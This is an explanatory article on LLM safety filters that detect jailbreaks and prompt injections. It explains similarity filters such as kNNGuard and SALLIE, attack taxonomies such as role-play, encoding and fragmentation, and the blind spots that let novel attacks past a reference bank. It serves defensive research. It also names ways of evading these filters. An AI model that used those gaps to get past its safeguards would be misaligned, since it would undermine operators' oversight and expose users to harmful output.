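# Detecting new kinds of attack prompts in LLM safety filters: the limits of similarity to known attacks, and the signals used alongside it

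## What a safety filter does, and what makes an attack new to it

A safety filter, or guardrail, controls whether a prompt may reach a large language model (LLM) or whether the model's answer may reach the user. A filter is useful because the model's own training to refuse harmful requests can fail, and because an operator can change the filter without retraining the model. Many filters compare each new prompt with a reference bank, a curated set of labelled prompts, and classify it by the entries most similar to it. Such a similarity filter can detect rewordings of known attacks, but it has little evidence for classifying an attack that resembles nothing in the bank. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that need no example of the attack, such as how far a prompt departs from ordinary use or what happens inside the model as it processes the prompt.

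### Where the filter sits

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, sorts more than forty published filters by when they act. A pre-processing filter reads the prompt before the model does. Early examples computed perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text looks to a language model, which catches attacks that end in a string of gibberish but few others. Later ones judge the meaning of the prompt or the intention behind it. If the filter blocks the prompt, the operator saves the cost of running the model.

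A post-processing filter checks the model's answer, sometimes together with the prompt. It can still catch an attack whose prompt looked innocent, because the attack only works if the answer contains the harmful content. The filter adds delay because it can't run until the model has answered.

An intra-processing filter measures the model's internal activity while it processes the prompt. Many of these filters use hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Building such a filter requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a closed model over the internet usually doesn't have.

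Wang and colleagues also divided filters by technique. Some follow fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden patterns. Others are statistical models or trained classifiers, including nearest-neighbour methods such as the similarity filter. A third type uses another LLM as the judge. Wang and colleagues expect rules to do poorly on techniques that match no known pattern. They expect statistical models to work better on new attacks but to need a lot of training data. These expectations are based on how the methods work, and only an experiment can show how well a given classifier handles new attacks.

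A prompt that gets past the filter may still fail as an attack, because the model may refuse it. The survey counts a jailbreak as successful only if the filter allows the exchange and the model then produces harmful content. A filter's miss rate is therefore not the same as the attack success rate of the whole system.

### What it must separate

The first class of input is safe prompts, some of which look alarming, such as a novelist's request for a villain's threatening speech, a nurse's question about overdoses, or a block of encoded text from a programmer. The second is plainly harmful requests, which explicitly ask for something forbidden. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get around the model's safety constraints. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) treats jailbreaks as a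 special case of prompt injection, which is the use of text to make a model do something other than its intended task. In an indirect injection, the hostile instruction arrives through a web page, a file or a tool's output, and the user may not know it is there.

Maple and colleagues, writing for the industry consortium MLCommons, distinguish hazards from attacks, which people often confuse. A hazard is a kind of harm, such as violent crime or a breach of privacy, and an attack is the method someone uses to try to bring it about. Any attack can be used for many hazards, and the same hazard can result from different attacks.

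*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on the same requests with and without a jailbreak disguising them. For requests about violent crime, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.56% without the jailbreak to 16.67% with it. The absolute figures are rough, because the automated judge wrongly marked 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and passed 16.4% of unsafe ones, but the models still refused the disguised requests noticeably less often than the plain ones.

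A filter that has learned only forbidden subjects can miss a well-disguised attack, while one that has learned only disguises will block harmless prompts that resemble them, such as the novelist's. Maple and colleagues point out that a developer can make a system look resistant by training it to reject anything shaped like a jailbreak, even when the content is harmless.

### Distances, scores and error rates

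A filter that compares prompts by meaning first turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. It does this with a neural network trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. For example, "How do I bake bread?" might become (3, 4), "What goes into a simple loaf?" might become (4, 3), and "Why does my router keep dropping out?" might become (4, −3).

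The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity: the cosine of the angle between two lists when one draws them as arrows from the origin. Multiply the lists position by position, add the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

All three arrows have length 5. The two bread questions score (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96. Bread and router score (3×4 − 4×3) / 25 = 0. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

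Whatever its method, a filter usually ends with one number per prompt, and the operator picks a threshold above which the filter flags. The true positive rate is the share of attacks flagged; the false positive rate is the share of safe prompts flagged. Say that four attacks score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five safe prompts score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1:

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
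|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 40% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To compare filters without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen safe prompt. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the attack scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

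An operator who must catch nearly all attacks will care more about FPR@95, the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of attacks. With only four attacks, that means catching all four, and the filter then blocks 40% of safe prompts even though its AUROC looks respectable.

### What "zero-day" means for a prompt

The term "zero day" comes from software piracy. According to Wordfence's *Understanding Zero Day Exploits & Disclosures*, pirates in the 1990s sorted stolen programs on bulletin boards by the number of days since public release, so "30 Day" software had been out for a month. Security specialists later applied the term to attacks. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *zero day attack* as one that exploits a "previously unknown hardware, firmware, or software vulnerability". Some practitioners also use "zero-day malware" for a malicious program that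 no existing detection pattern matches.

A zero-day prompt is closest to that last usage. It is an attack prompt from a family that is absent from the filter's stored examples and training data when the prompt arrives. A family is a group of attack prompts that work by the same mechanism. Whether a prompt is zero-day depends on the filter, so a jailbreak that has circulated on public forums for two years is still a zero-day prompt for a filter whose builders never collected any prompts from its family.

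A reference bank works partly like a set of classic virus signatures, which are fragments or fingerprints of known malicious files that antivirus software tries to match. Both depend on someone having already found an example of the attack, so both leave a gap between an attack's first use and the next update. But changing one byte of a file changes its fingerprint completely, whereas changing one word of a prompt normally moves its embedding only a little, so a single stored example can cover many similar rewordings.

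A more serious difference between jailbreaks and software exploits is how they can be fixed. A software vendor can often patch the flaw an exploit depends on, which stops every exploit of that flaw. Jailbreaks work through ordinary language, and there is no single faulty line of code to correct. Adding an example to the bank of known attacks helps the filter catch similar prompts, but an attacker needs no programming skill to write one that is different enough to get past it.

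### Four degrees of novelty

A reference bank might contain only one type of attack, a role-play prompt in which the user asks the model to act in a stage play as a character who follows no rules.

An attack is least new when only its wording changes, as when someone renames the character, swaps in synonyms and shortens the stage directions. The result is a variant, meaning a reworded attack from a known family, and similarity filters are built to catch these.

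A new template keeps the mechanism of a known attack but changes the text around it. For example, a stage play becomes a radio quiz or a museum tour, with different participants and a different layout, but the prompt still works by getting the model to speak as somebody else. The attack belongs to the same family, but its embedding is much less certain to be close to those of the stored examples.

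An attack with a new mechanism drops the role-play. The user might instead write the request in a code that the model can read, or split it into harmless-looking pieces for the model to join. No stored prompt works this way, so the attack is a zero-day prompt in the strict sense.

In the last kind, a user asks a direct question, in everyday language, about a harm that nobody has labeled, such as the misuse of a product that went on sale after the operator compiled the bank. In MLCommons' terms, the hazard is new and there is no attack. Signals that look for odd or contorted prompts miss it because it reads like any other question. Operators of deployed filters report both new harm categories and new techniques.

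### Families, and where one ends

The MLCommons taxonomy makes the idea of an attack family somewhat more precise. Maple and colleagues classify attacks only by how the attacker manipulates a single prompt to make the model break its rules. The taxonomy has four families, each with two categories, and seventeen mechanisms at the lowest level, called leaves.

| Family | What the attacker manipulates | Categories |
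|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | The surface of the request, keeping its meaning | Hand edits to one prompt; changes designed for reuse across many prompts |
| Encoding Abuse | The representation of the text | Encodings and Unicode tricks; wrappers such as data formats |
| Overt Carriers | The open framing of the request | Direct orders to ignore the rules; role-play and templates |
| Composition & Ordering | The arrangement of the parts | Innocent context around a harmful core; fragments for the model to assemble |

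The scheme assigns each prompt to exactly one leaf, according to its dominant mechanism. It excludes indirect injections, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and prompts that mix several techniques with none dominant. Each mechanism can take many surface forms, as MLCommons (2026) noted when it announced the scheme, so even a single leaf covers an open-ended set of variants.

Families also differ in how well they work. In the v1.0 benchmark, role-play and templates drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time and wrappers 32.8%, while encoding tricks, direct overrides and both kinds of perturbation did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. Maple and colleagues suspect that some of the tested models failed to decode the encoded prompts. If they are right, a family that looks weak can become dangerous when the operator installs a more capable model. The benchmark covers only known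 classes of attack, so a good score on it is not evidence about zero-day prompts.

When an attack fits no leaf of the taxonomy, its builders first try more precise definitions. If that fails, they describe what is new about the attack, draft a candidate branch, look for other attacks that use the same trick, and reclassify the whole collection to see whether the branch is worth keeping. Their example is a prompt that exploits the limit on how much text a model can process. This is a sensible way to maintain a taxonomy, but a filter has to classify the first such prompt before anyone has a second one to compare it with.

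Other researchers classify attacks differently. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts them into seven families, including persuasion. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts them by the weakness in the model's training that they exploit: safety training that does not cover all of the model's abilities, conflicting objectives, or a lack of robustness. A fourth group covers attacks that combine these. Wang and colleagues group single-turn attacks largely by how the attacker produces them.

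These choices determine which attacks count as new. Wang and colleagues' survey groups word substitution, splitting a request into fragments and encoding it as "implicit jailbreaks", whereas the MLCommons scheme spreads them over three families. If a filter's bank contains only word substitutions, an encoded prompt comes from a known family under the survey's grouping but is a zero-day prompt under the MLCommons scheme. In other cases, the survey makes the finer distinction. MLCommons puts strings that an attacker finds by automated search and appends to a request in its Perturbation family, along with misspellings and paraphrases, while the survey treats optimised attacks as a separate type.

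A similarity filter computes distances and does not use family labels, so its output is the same under every taxonomy. The taxonomy does affect what an evaluator can claim. In a held-out family test, the evaluator keeps every example of one family out of the training data and the reference bank, then measures how many of those attacks the filter catches. Holding out all of Perturbation is a much harder test than holding out one leaf of it while its neighbours stay in the bank. A reported success on an "unseen family" therefore means little unless the evaluator states which taxonomy was used and at which level the family was held out.

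## Building a filter from known attacks

*An NMF-Based Building Block for Interpretable Neural Networks With Continual Learning* (2023) explains that nearest-neighbour methods learn only by storing examples. Someone building a similarity filter with these methods therefore spends most of their effort choosing the examples, and the rest on a few settings that control how the filter compares new prompts with them.

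### The procedure

To build a filter, developers first collect prompts and label each one safe or harmful. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) combined three sources: a large collection that included jailbreaks people had shared online, a small set they produced with automated attack tools, and an existing jailbreak dataset. Such sources are convenient, but they limit the filter's attack examples to those that someone has published or already knows how to generate.

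Next, the builder removes duplicates. Galinkin and Sablotny had 17,085 prompts left after this step, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks. Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, removed almost 16% of their prompts from public datasets, going from 553,185 to 467,057. Duplicates are a particular problem in a reference bank because five copies of one prompt can take up five places among the nearest neighbours, so that a single example decides the result. Duplicates shared between the bank and the test set also make evaluation unreliable, because a filter can easily classify a prompt that is already in its bank. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, therefore dropped test prompts from a content-safety dataset if they were identical to a bank entry or shared its first 200 characters, although these checks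 would miss a paraphrase.

The third step is to choose how to represent each prompt as a vector, or list of numbers. The simplest choice is an embedding model. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 produces 384 numbers and ignores everything after the first 256 tokens, while the much larger NV-Embed-v1 produces 4,096 numbers and accepts up to 4,096 tokens. The alternative is to run the prompt through an LLM and use the LLM's hidden states, usually those at the last token, because only those are computed from the whole prompt.

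The builder then computes a vector for every stored prompt and saves it with the prompt's label. A hundred vectors fit in an ordinary array. Larger banks can be stored in a vector database, a program that quickly finds the stored vectors closest to a given one. Vigil, an open-source filter for LLM applications, uses a vector database.

The filter converts each new prompt into a vector with the same model and retrieves the k nearest stored prompts, where the builder chooses k. Galinkin and Sablotny got much better results with cosine similarity than with the straight-line distance between vectors.

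Finally, the filter turns the neighbours into a score and compares that score with a threshold. The simplest score is the share of neighbours that are harmful:

s(x) = (1/k) Σ yᵢ, summed over the k nearest neighbours of prompt x

Here yᵢ is 1 if neighbour i is harmful and 0 if it is safe. If four of five neighbours are harmful, the score is 0.8, and a filter with a threshold of 0.6 flags the prompt.

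### One-sided match and two-class vote

People use the name "similarity filter" for two designs that make different mistakes. In a one-sided match, the filter compares the prompt only with stored attacks and flags it if the closest one is close enough:

flag x if max cos(x, a) ≥ t, taken over all stored attacks a

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) describes embedding-based defences as a comparison with known harmful patterns. These defences do not use safe prompts to make the decision.

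In a two-class vote, the bank also contains safe prompts, and the filter uses the score s(x) above. In the plain version, the score depends on which stored prompts are closest, not on how close they are.

Three invented prompts show how the designs can give different results. The one-sided match has a threshold of 0.80, and the vote uses k = 3 and flags at 0.5 or more.

| New prompt | Nearest stored prompts, with cosine similarity | One-sided match | Two-class vote |
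|---|---|---|---|
| A reworded role-play attack | attack 0.93, attack 0.90, safe 0.79 | flags | 2/3, flags |
| A novelist's request for a villain's speech | safe 0.91, safe 0.88, attack 0.83 | flags | 1/3, passes |
| A prompt unlike anything stored | attack 0.31, safe 0.30, attack 0.29 | passes | 2/3, flags |

Both designs catch the variant. The one-sided match also blocks the novelist's request because it is close to a stored attack, but the two-class vote passes it because two safe prompts are closer. To stop such false alarms in a one-sided match, an operator has to raise the threshold or delete the attack from the bank, and either change may let real attacks through. In a two-class vote, the operator can add the blocked request to the bank as a safe example.

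The one-sided match passes the last prompt by default, whatever it contains. The vote flags it, but only because two of its three nearest neighbours happen to be attacks. All three are almost unrelated to the prompt, and with slightly different distances it would have passed. A two-class vote always produces a score, and the score alone doesn't show whether the neighbours were similar enough to the prompt to be informative.

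### Plain lookup against trained classifiers

A builder who has embeddings and labels can instead train a conventional classifier on them. Galinkin and Sablotny, at NVIDIA, compared the two approaches. Their lookup filter counted each retrieved jailbreak as positive and any other retrieved prompt as negative, then averaged the results. The trained classifiers included neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees, each fitted to a random part of the data.

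They reported the F1 score, a common single figure for classifiers:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of attacks flagged, FP the number of safe prompts flagged, and FN the number of attacks missed. A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1. In the example from the previous section, the filter with a threshold of 0.5 caught three of four attacks and flagged one safe prompt, so its F1 is 6 / (6 + 1 + 1) = 0.75. F1 also depends on the ratio of attacks to safe prompts in the test set. With ten times as many safe prompts and the same error rates, it would fall to 6 / (6 + 10 + 1) = 0.35.

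| Detector and embedding model | F1 | Safe prompts flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, k = 1 (NV-Embed) | 0.793 | 3.1% | 12.0% |
| Lookup, k = 10 (NV-Embed) | 0.754 | 4.1% | 12.6% |
| Neural network (NV-Embed) | 0.824 | 2.4% | 13.1% |
| Random forest (Snowflake) | 0.833 | 0.9% | 21.9% |

The random forest had the best F1 and wrongly flagged only about 9 safe prompts in 1,000, compared with 31 for the lookup with one neighbour, but it missed nearly twice as many attacks as the lookup. The fairest comparison is between the lookup and the neural network, because both used the same embeddings. The lookup only stores examples, yet it did almost as well as the trained network, wrongly flagging slightly more safe prompts and missing slightly fewer attacks.

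The trained classifiers were also less dependable on other data. The same random forest missed only 4.3% of attacks on JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts from online communities, but it missed 81% of the prompts labelled as jailbreaks in ToxicChat, which contains many kinds of undesirable prompt. JailbreakHub comes from the same research group as the largest part of the training data, so the classifier may have done well there partly because the prompts were familiar. Galinkin and Sablotny did not report the lookup's results on either dataset, so it is unclear whether it would have done better.

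Ayub and Majumdar compared only trained classifiers, using three embedding models. When they reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and plotted them, they found no clear boundary between malicious and benign prompts. Their random forests beat logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, and the best one had an F1 of 0.867 and an AUROC of 0.764. The F1 is probably an average over both classes, with benign prompts given more than three quarters of the weight, because an F1 that high on malicious prompts alone would require an AUROC of at least 0.83. The AUROC is therefore the better guide to how well the classifier separated the two classes.

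A nearest-neighbour vote can work without a clear boundary between safe and harmful prompts, as long as prompts in each small local group share a label. The groups themselves can be scattered. The method has trouble when safe and harmful prompts use the same words and so end up close together, as a programming question and a request to run malicious code may do. A different representation might separate them.

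### How kNNGuard works

*kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) combines an ordinary embedding of the prompt with a representation taken from inside an off-the-shelf LLM, without changing the LLM's weights. The filter labels the prompt safe or harmful by a vote among its k nearest neighbours (the "kNN" in the name) in a bank of labelled prompts. The standard bank has only 50 safe and 50 harmful prompts. Ronchetti, who later tested the filter independently, restated the algorithm and its settings in full.

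The filter first puts a short instruction before the prompt, telling the LLM to classify allowed inputs as on-topic and forbidden ones as off-topic. It then runs the LLM once, without generating an answer, and records the hidden state at the last token in nine layers spaced evenly through the model. Because of the instruction, the model would begin generating its classification right after this token.

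Some positions in a hidden state vary much more than others and would dominate any distance measurement. The filter therefore standardises each position by subtracting its mean over the 100 bank prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. It then scales the whole vector to length 1.

In each layer ℓ, the filter computes the cosine distance dᵢ = 1 − cos(x, xᵢ) to every bank prompt and keeps the 13 nearest. Closer neighbours count for more, with weights wᵢ = 1/dᵢ, and the layer's score is the weighted share of harmful neighbours:

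s_ℓ(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose there were only three neighbours, a harmful one at distance 0.1, a safe one at 0.2 and a harmful one at 0.4. Their weights are 10, 5 and 2.5, so the score is 12.5 / 17.5 = 0.71, slightly higher than the unweighted 0.67. The weighting depends only on relative distances, so the score would be the same if all three were four times as far away.

Some layers separate safe from harmful prompts better than others. The filter measures this on the bank with the Fisher ratio, which divides the gap between the classes by the spread within them:

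J_ℓ = B_ℓ / W_ℓ

B_ℓ is the squared distance between the average safe vector and the average harmful vector. To get W_ℓ, the filter takes the mean squared distance of each class's prompts from their own average and adds the two results. It then converts the ratios into layer weights that sum to 1, and uses them to average the layer scores:

α_ℓ = exp(J_ℓ) / Σ exp(J_m), summed over the nine layers m

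s_act(x) = Σ α_ℓ s_ℓ(x)

A layer whose ratio is higher by 0.5 gets about 1.65 times the weight, so no layer drops out entirely.

The second branch applies the same distance-weighted vote to embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, computed without the instruction. Each prompt has only one vector, so this branch needs no layer weights. Its score is s_emb(x).

To combine the branches, the filter treats a score's distance from 0.5 as its confidence: c = |s − 0.5|. If the two confidences differ by more than 0.1, it uses the more confident branch and ignores the other. Otherwise, it averages the scores in proportion to their confidence:

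s(x) = (c_act s_act + c_emb s_emb) / (c_act + c_emb)

For example, if the hidden-state score is 0.80 and the embedding score is 0.45, their confidences are 0.30 and 0.05, and the final score is 0.80. If the embedding score is 0.25 instead, its confidence is 0.25, the gap in confidence is 0.05, and the blended score is 0.55. Confidence here measures only how strongly a prompt's 13 nearest neighbours agree on a label, so a prompt far from every bank entry can still get a confident score.

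### What kNNGuard achieved

Abdelfattah and colleagues tested the filter in six domains and reported F1 scores that matched or beat those of fine-tuned guardrails, which are models trained further on labelled safety data. The filter ran 2.7 times as fast as the best comparable guardrail and ten times as fast as a fine-tuned safety classifier.

Mindgard, the security company that developed the filter with Lancaster University, gives more detailed figures in its post *kNNGuard* (2026). Averaged over the six domains, F1 was 87.4%, the false positive and false negative rates added up to 26.3%, and the filter took about 47 milliseconds per prompt. The best comparable topic filter, Llama Nemotron Topic Guard V1, had an F1 of 82.7% and took 126 milliseconds. Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 had an F1 of 79.2% and took 455 milliseconds, but Mindgard ran it only on the safety domains it was built for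 and cautions that the results are not fully comparable.

kNNGuard's F1 also varied widely between tasks. In the three domains about staying on topic, it was 99.1% for code instructions, 99.3% for code outputs and 95.3% for medical prompts. The other three domains were general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Mindgard describes these as more challenging, but its post doesn't give their F1 scores. If the overall average of 87% weights each domain equally, these three must average about 77%. A builder who wants to catch attacks should expect an F1 closer to 77% than to 87%.

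Ronchetti's test gives some idea of how the filter performs outside its developers' own work. He ran it on two models with about four billion parameters each, using Aegis 2.0, a dataset of harmful and harmless content that Abdelfattah and colleagues had also used. On prompts of up to 256 tokens, the AUROC was 0.810 with Qwen3.5-4B and 0.746 with Gemma-4-E4B-it, and it was lower on long prompts. At that accuracy the filter is useful as one signal, but hardly good enough to block prompts on its own. Because the results differed between the two models, a builder also can't assume that published results will carry over to another LLM.

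### SALLIE

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) describes a similar filter built at the software company Intuit, with a simpler vote and a far larger bank. It checks text and images for jailbreaks and prompt injections, using the hidden states of small open-weight models that can process both kinds of input.

SALLIE also takes the hidden state at the last token. In some configurations it first compresses the vector with principal component analysis, a standard method for describing data with fewer numbers. In each layer, the score is the plain share of malicious prompts among the k nearest neighbours:

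p_ℓ(x) = (1/k) Σ yᵢ

It then takes the simple average over an unbroken range of layers L and flags the prompt if the average reaches a threshold τ:

p̄(x) = (1/|L|) Σ p_ℓ(x), flag if p̄(x) ≥ τ

For text on Microsoft's Phi-3.5 model, the chosen settings were k = 5, the first 16 layers, and τ = 0.65. This gives 80 votes, and the filter flags a prompt when about 52 or more are malicious. It uses no distance weights, layer weights or second branch.

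The bank contained about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples. Azov and colleagues used a validation set of another 15,000 benign and 5,000 malicious examples to find the settings that missed the fewest attacks while flagging no more than 0.1% of benign examples. They then measured performance on a separate set of about 1,000 benign and 1,550 malicious examples.

On Phi-3.5, SALLIE's overall F1 was 0.87, with 0.96 on images and 0.79 on text. It caught all 646 image attacks but flagged 11% of the benign images. On text, it flagged only 3 of 600 benign prompts (0.5%) but missed 39% of jailbreaks and 32% of prompt injections. The overall F1 alone shows neither the low false positive rate on text nor the modest detection rate that goes with it.

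The 0.5% rate is five times the limit set during validation. Three prompts are too few to estimate it precisely, but on Google's Gemma-3 the same procedure flagged 6% of benign text, sixty times the limit. The benign text used for validation was almost entirely exam questions, while the test prompts were of other kinds, including general instructions and hotel reviews. A threshold that works for one kind of benign text can flag far too much of another.

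How SALLIE compares with other methods also depends on which errors matter. A rival detector with a contrastive score, which compares a prompt's distance to safe examples with its distance to harmful ones, had a higher F1 of 0.91 on Phi-3.5, but it flagged 32% of benign text. This barely lowered its F1 because the test set contained more attacks than benign prompts, unlike most real traffic. GPT-4.1-Mini, which Azov and colleagues simply instructed to judge each input, did better than both, with an F1 of 0.93 and almost no false positives. On text alone it scored 0.98 against SALLIE's 0.79. However, an LLM judge has to generate a verdict for every input, and using this one means sending the input to an outside company.

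Results also varied with the model that supplied the hidden states. For one test set, Azov and colleagues rendered 140 hostile instructions as images in a layout absent from the bank. The filter caught all of them with Phi-3.5 and none with Gemma-3, although the prompts in the bank were the same. With the even smaller SmolVLM2, the overall F1 was only 0.52.

### Why builders choose similarity filters

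The main reason to use similarity filters is that they are easy to build, change and inspect, since these results do not show them to be the most accurate option.

The clearest advantage of this kind of filter is that it is quick to build. Mindgard reports that kNNGuard's standard bank of 100 prompts took 7.95 seconds to build, compared with almost seven hours for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute and adjusts a small number of added weights. The fairer comparison is with Mindgard's bank of 13,854 prompts, which took 6.9 minutes to build, about sixty times faster than the fine-tuning. These times exclude finding and labelling prompts, which people must do for both methods.

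A "training-free" filter can still need tuning. Azov and colleagues tuned theirs for each model, separately for text and images. They tried all 175 combinations of five values of k, five levels of compression and seven layer ranges, and chose a threshold for each combination. That search needed thousands of labelled examples beyond those in the bank. A builder who accepts kNNGuard's published values has fewer settings to search, but still needs to choose a threshold.

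Once the filter is running, an operator can add a newly discovered attack by computing one more set of vectors, and can remove a mislabelled prompt as quickly. In a bank of 65,000 entries, a single entry affects only the scores of similar prompts. In kNNGuard's bank of 100, it also slightly shifts the means, standard deviations and layer weights, so scores can change for prompts unrelated to the new attack. The operator therefore needs to recheck the false positive rate after even a small update.

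The other practical advantage is that when the filter blocks a prompt, a reviewer can look up the stored examples that produced the score. The three closest might all be role-play attacks, for instance. A trained classifier usually gives only a number. Explaining a block is simplest with a single embedding, which gives one list of neighbours. kNNGuard has up to ten lists, one for each of its nine layers and one for the embedding, and these lists may differ.

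Listing the stored examples nearest to a prompt makes weak decisions easier to spot. If the examples have nothing recognisable in common with the prompt, a reviewer has good reason to distrust the score, whether it was high or low. The list doesn't explain why the model placed the prompts close together, though, and the reviewer may find that they share only a topic or a writing style.

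## Why an attack missing from the reference bank gets through

### When no match counts as safe

A filter that compares prompts only with stored attacks passes any prompt far from all of them, whether it is a bread recipe or an attack from an unknown family. The stored attacks provide no evidence about the unknown one, so the filter treats it as safe.

Jaiswal and colleagues say one weakness of embedding-based matching is that it struggles with new attacks that lie in a different region of embedding space from the stored ones. They add that attackers can exploit this by writing prompts as unlike known attacks as possible. In their test of 74 attack prompts per model, the larger models among the six small open ones tested still gave unsafe answers to roughly 25–30% of the prompts with such a filter in place. That figure covers the filter and the model together, so it doesn't show how many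 failures came from a missing match.

Some builders store descriptions of attack techniques as well as individual prompts. The filter in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) first compares a prompt with the three most similar stored jailbreaks. If none of them is close, it checks the prompt against summaries of jailbreak strategies taken from research papers and technical reports. This can catch a new template that follows a known technique. An attack with a new mechanism has no summary to match, so it can pass this check too.

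### How a vote loses the distance

A two-class vote has a different blind spot. Suppose that a prompt's three nearest neighbours are a safe prompt at cosine distance 0.80, another safe prompt at 0.82 and a malicious one at 0.85. With the inverse-distance weights that kNNGuard uses, their votes count for 1.25, 1.22 and 1.18, and the score is the malicious share of the total:

s = 1.18 / (1.25 + 1.22 + 1.18) = 0.32

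In an ordinary embedding space, a distance of 0.80 means a cosine similarity of only 0.20, so the three neighbours are barely related to the prompt. If every distance were ten times smaller (0.080, 0.082 and 0.085), the similarities would be about 0.92, which is typical of close rewordings. The weights would be 12.5, 12.2 and 11.8, and the score would be 11.8 / 36.5, which is again 0.32.

The same thing happens with any scaling factor c:

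Σ yᵢ/(c dᵢ) / Σ 1/(c dᵢ) = Σ yᵢ/dᵢ / Σ 1/dᵢ

The factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1 but also removes all information about how far away the neighbours are. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter passes both prompts, although the neighbours are good evidence about only one of them. SALLIE's score, the unweighted share of neighbours that are malicious, has the same limitation because it uses distance only to choose the neighbours.

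In kNNGuard, an uninformative vote can also override a better one. If the hidden-state score is 0.32 and the embedding score is 0.57, their confidences are 0.18 and 0.07. Because the confidences differ by more than 0.1, the filter uses only the hidden-state score and passes the prompt, even though the embedding score would have flagged it.

When a prompt resembles nothing in the bank, the result may depend on how many safe and malicious examples the bank contains. About 31% of the examples in the bank that Azov and colleagues built for SALLIE were malicious. If an unfamiliar prompt's neighbours were drawn at random from that bank, about 31% of them would be malicious on average, far below SALLIE's threshold of 0.65 for text on Phi-3.5. In a balanced bank such as kNNGuard's, the average would be 50%. Real neighbours are not drawn at random, but the calculation illustrates how a bank of mostly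 safe examples can favour letting unfamiliar prompts through.

### What open-set recognition adds

Researchers who work on image classifiers have studied this problem for years under the name open-set recognition: identifying inputs from categories that were absent from the training data. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, contrast it with closed-set recognition, in which a classifier estimates

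p(y | x, y ∈ F)

This is the probability of label y for input x, given that the correct label is in the set F of familiar categories. Similarly, a score of 0.32 from a vote among neighbours is a reasonable estimate of the risk only if the prompt is like the ones in the bank.

The comparison isn't exact, because a zero-day prompt still fits one of the two existing labels, "harmful", and only its attack family is new. But the filter would need a third possible result, "unknown", to separate such a prompt from one that is clearly safe.

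A score near 0.5 can't serve as that third result because it means the neighbours disagree, which also happens when a prompt closely resembles stored examples of both classes. According to *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021), the same problem affects classifiers that can decline to answer, which reject inputs that are ambiguous between known classes but can't discover unknown classes with a confidence threshold alone.

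*Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) notes that ordinary distance-based classifiers usually stop being valid once unknown classes can appear. It describes a nearest-neighbour method, OSNN, that has an "unknown" result. The method finds the nearest stored example u₁ and the nearest example u₂ from a different class, then computes

v = d(x, u₁) / d(x, u₂)

If v is at or below a chosen limit, the input gets the label of u₁; otherwise it is labelled unknown. In the example above, v is 0.80 / 0.85 = 0.94, so a limit of 0.8 would make the prompt unknown. But v would also be 0.94 if all the neighbours were ten times closer, because the ratio again cancels out the absolute distance. And if the two examples were at 0.60 and 0.90, v would be 0.67, and the method would accept the label of a neighbour that is not at all close. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) reports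 that the ratio seems to work better than a threshold on similarity alone, but that the limit must still be set by trial and error because the builder has no data from the unknown classes.

*Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) keeps the absolute distance. It trains a network so that the examples of each known class gather around a centre, and then computes a rejection score for each class:

γ = d × (1 − softmin(d))

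Here d is the distance to the class centre, and softmin converts the distances into shares that add up to 1, with the largest share for the nearest centre. The input is unknown if its score γ is above a threshold for every class. If a prompt is at distance 0.80 from the safe centre and 0.85 from the harmful one, its scores are 0.39 and 0.44. If both centres are ten times closer, the scores are 0.040 and 0.043. A threshold of 0.2 would therefore mark the distant prompt as unknown and accept the close one.

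The right threshold depends on the representation. Ronchetti measured distances in kNNGuard's standardised hidden states and found that even short inputs, the kind the bank was built for, were on average about 0.7 from their 13 nearest neighbours. A distance of 0.80 is therefore much less unusual there than it would be among ordinary embeddings.

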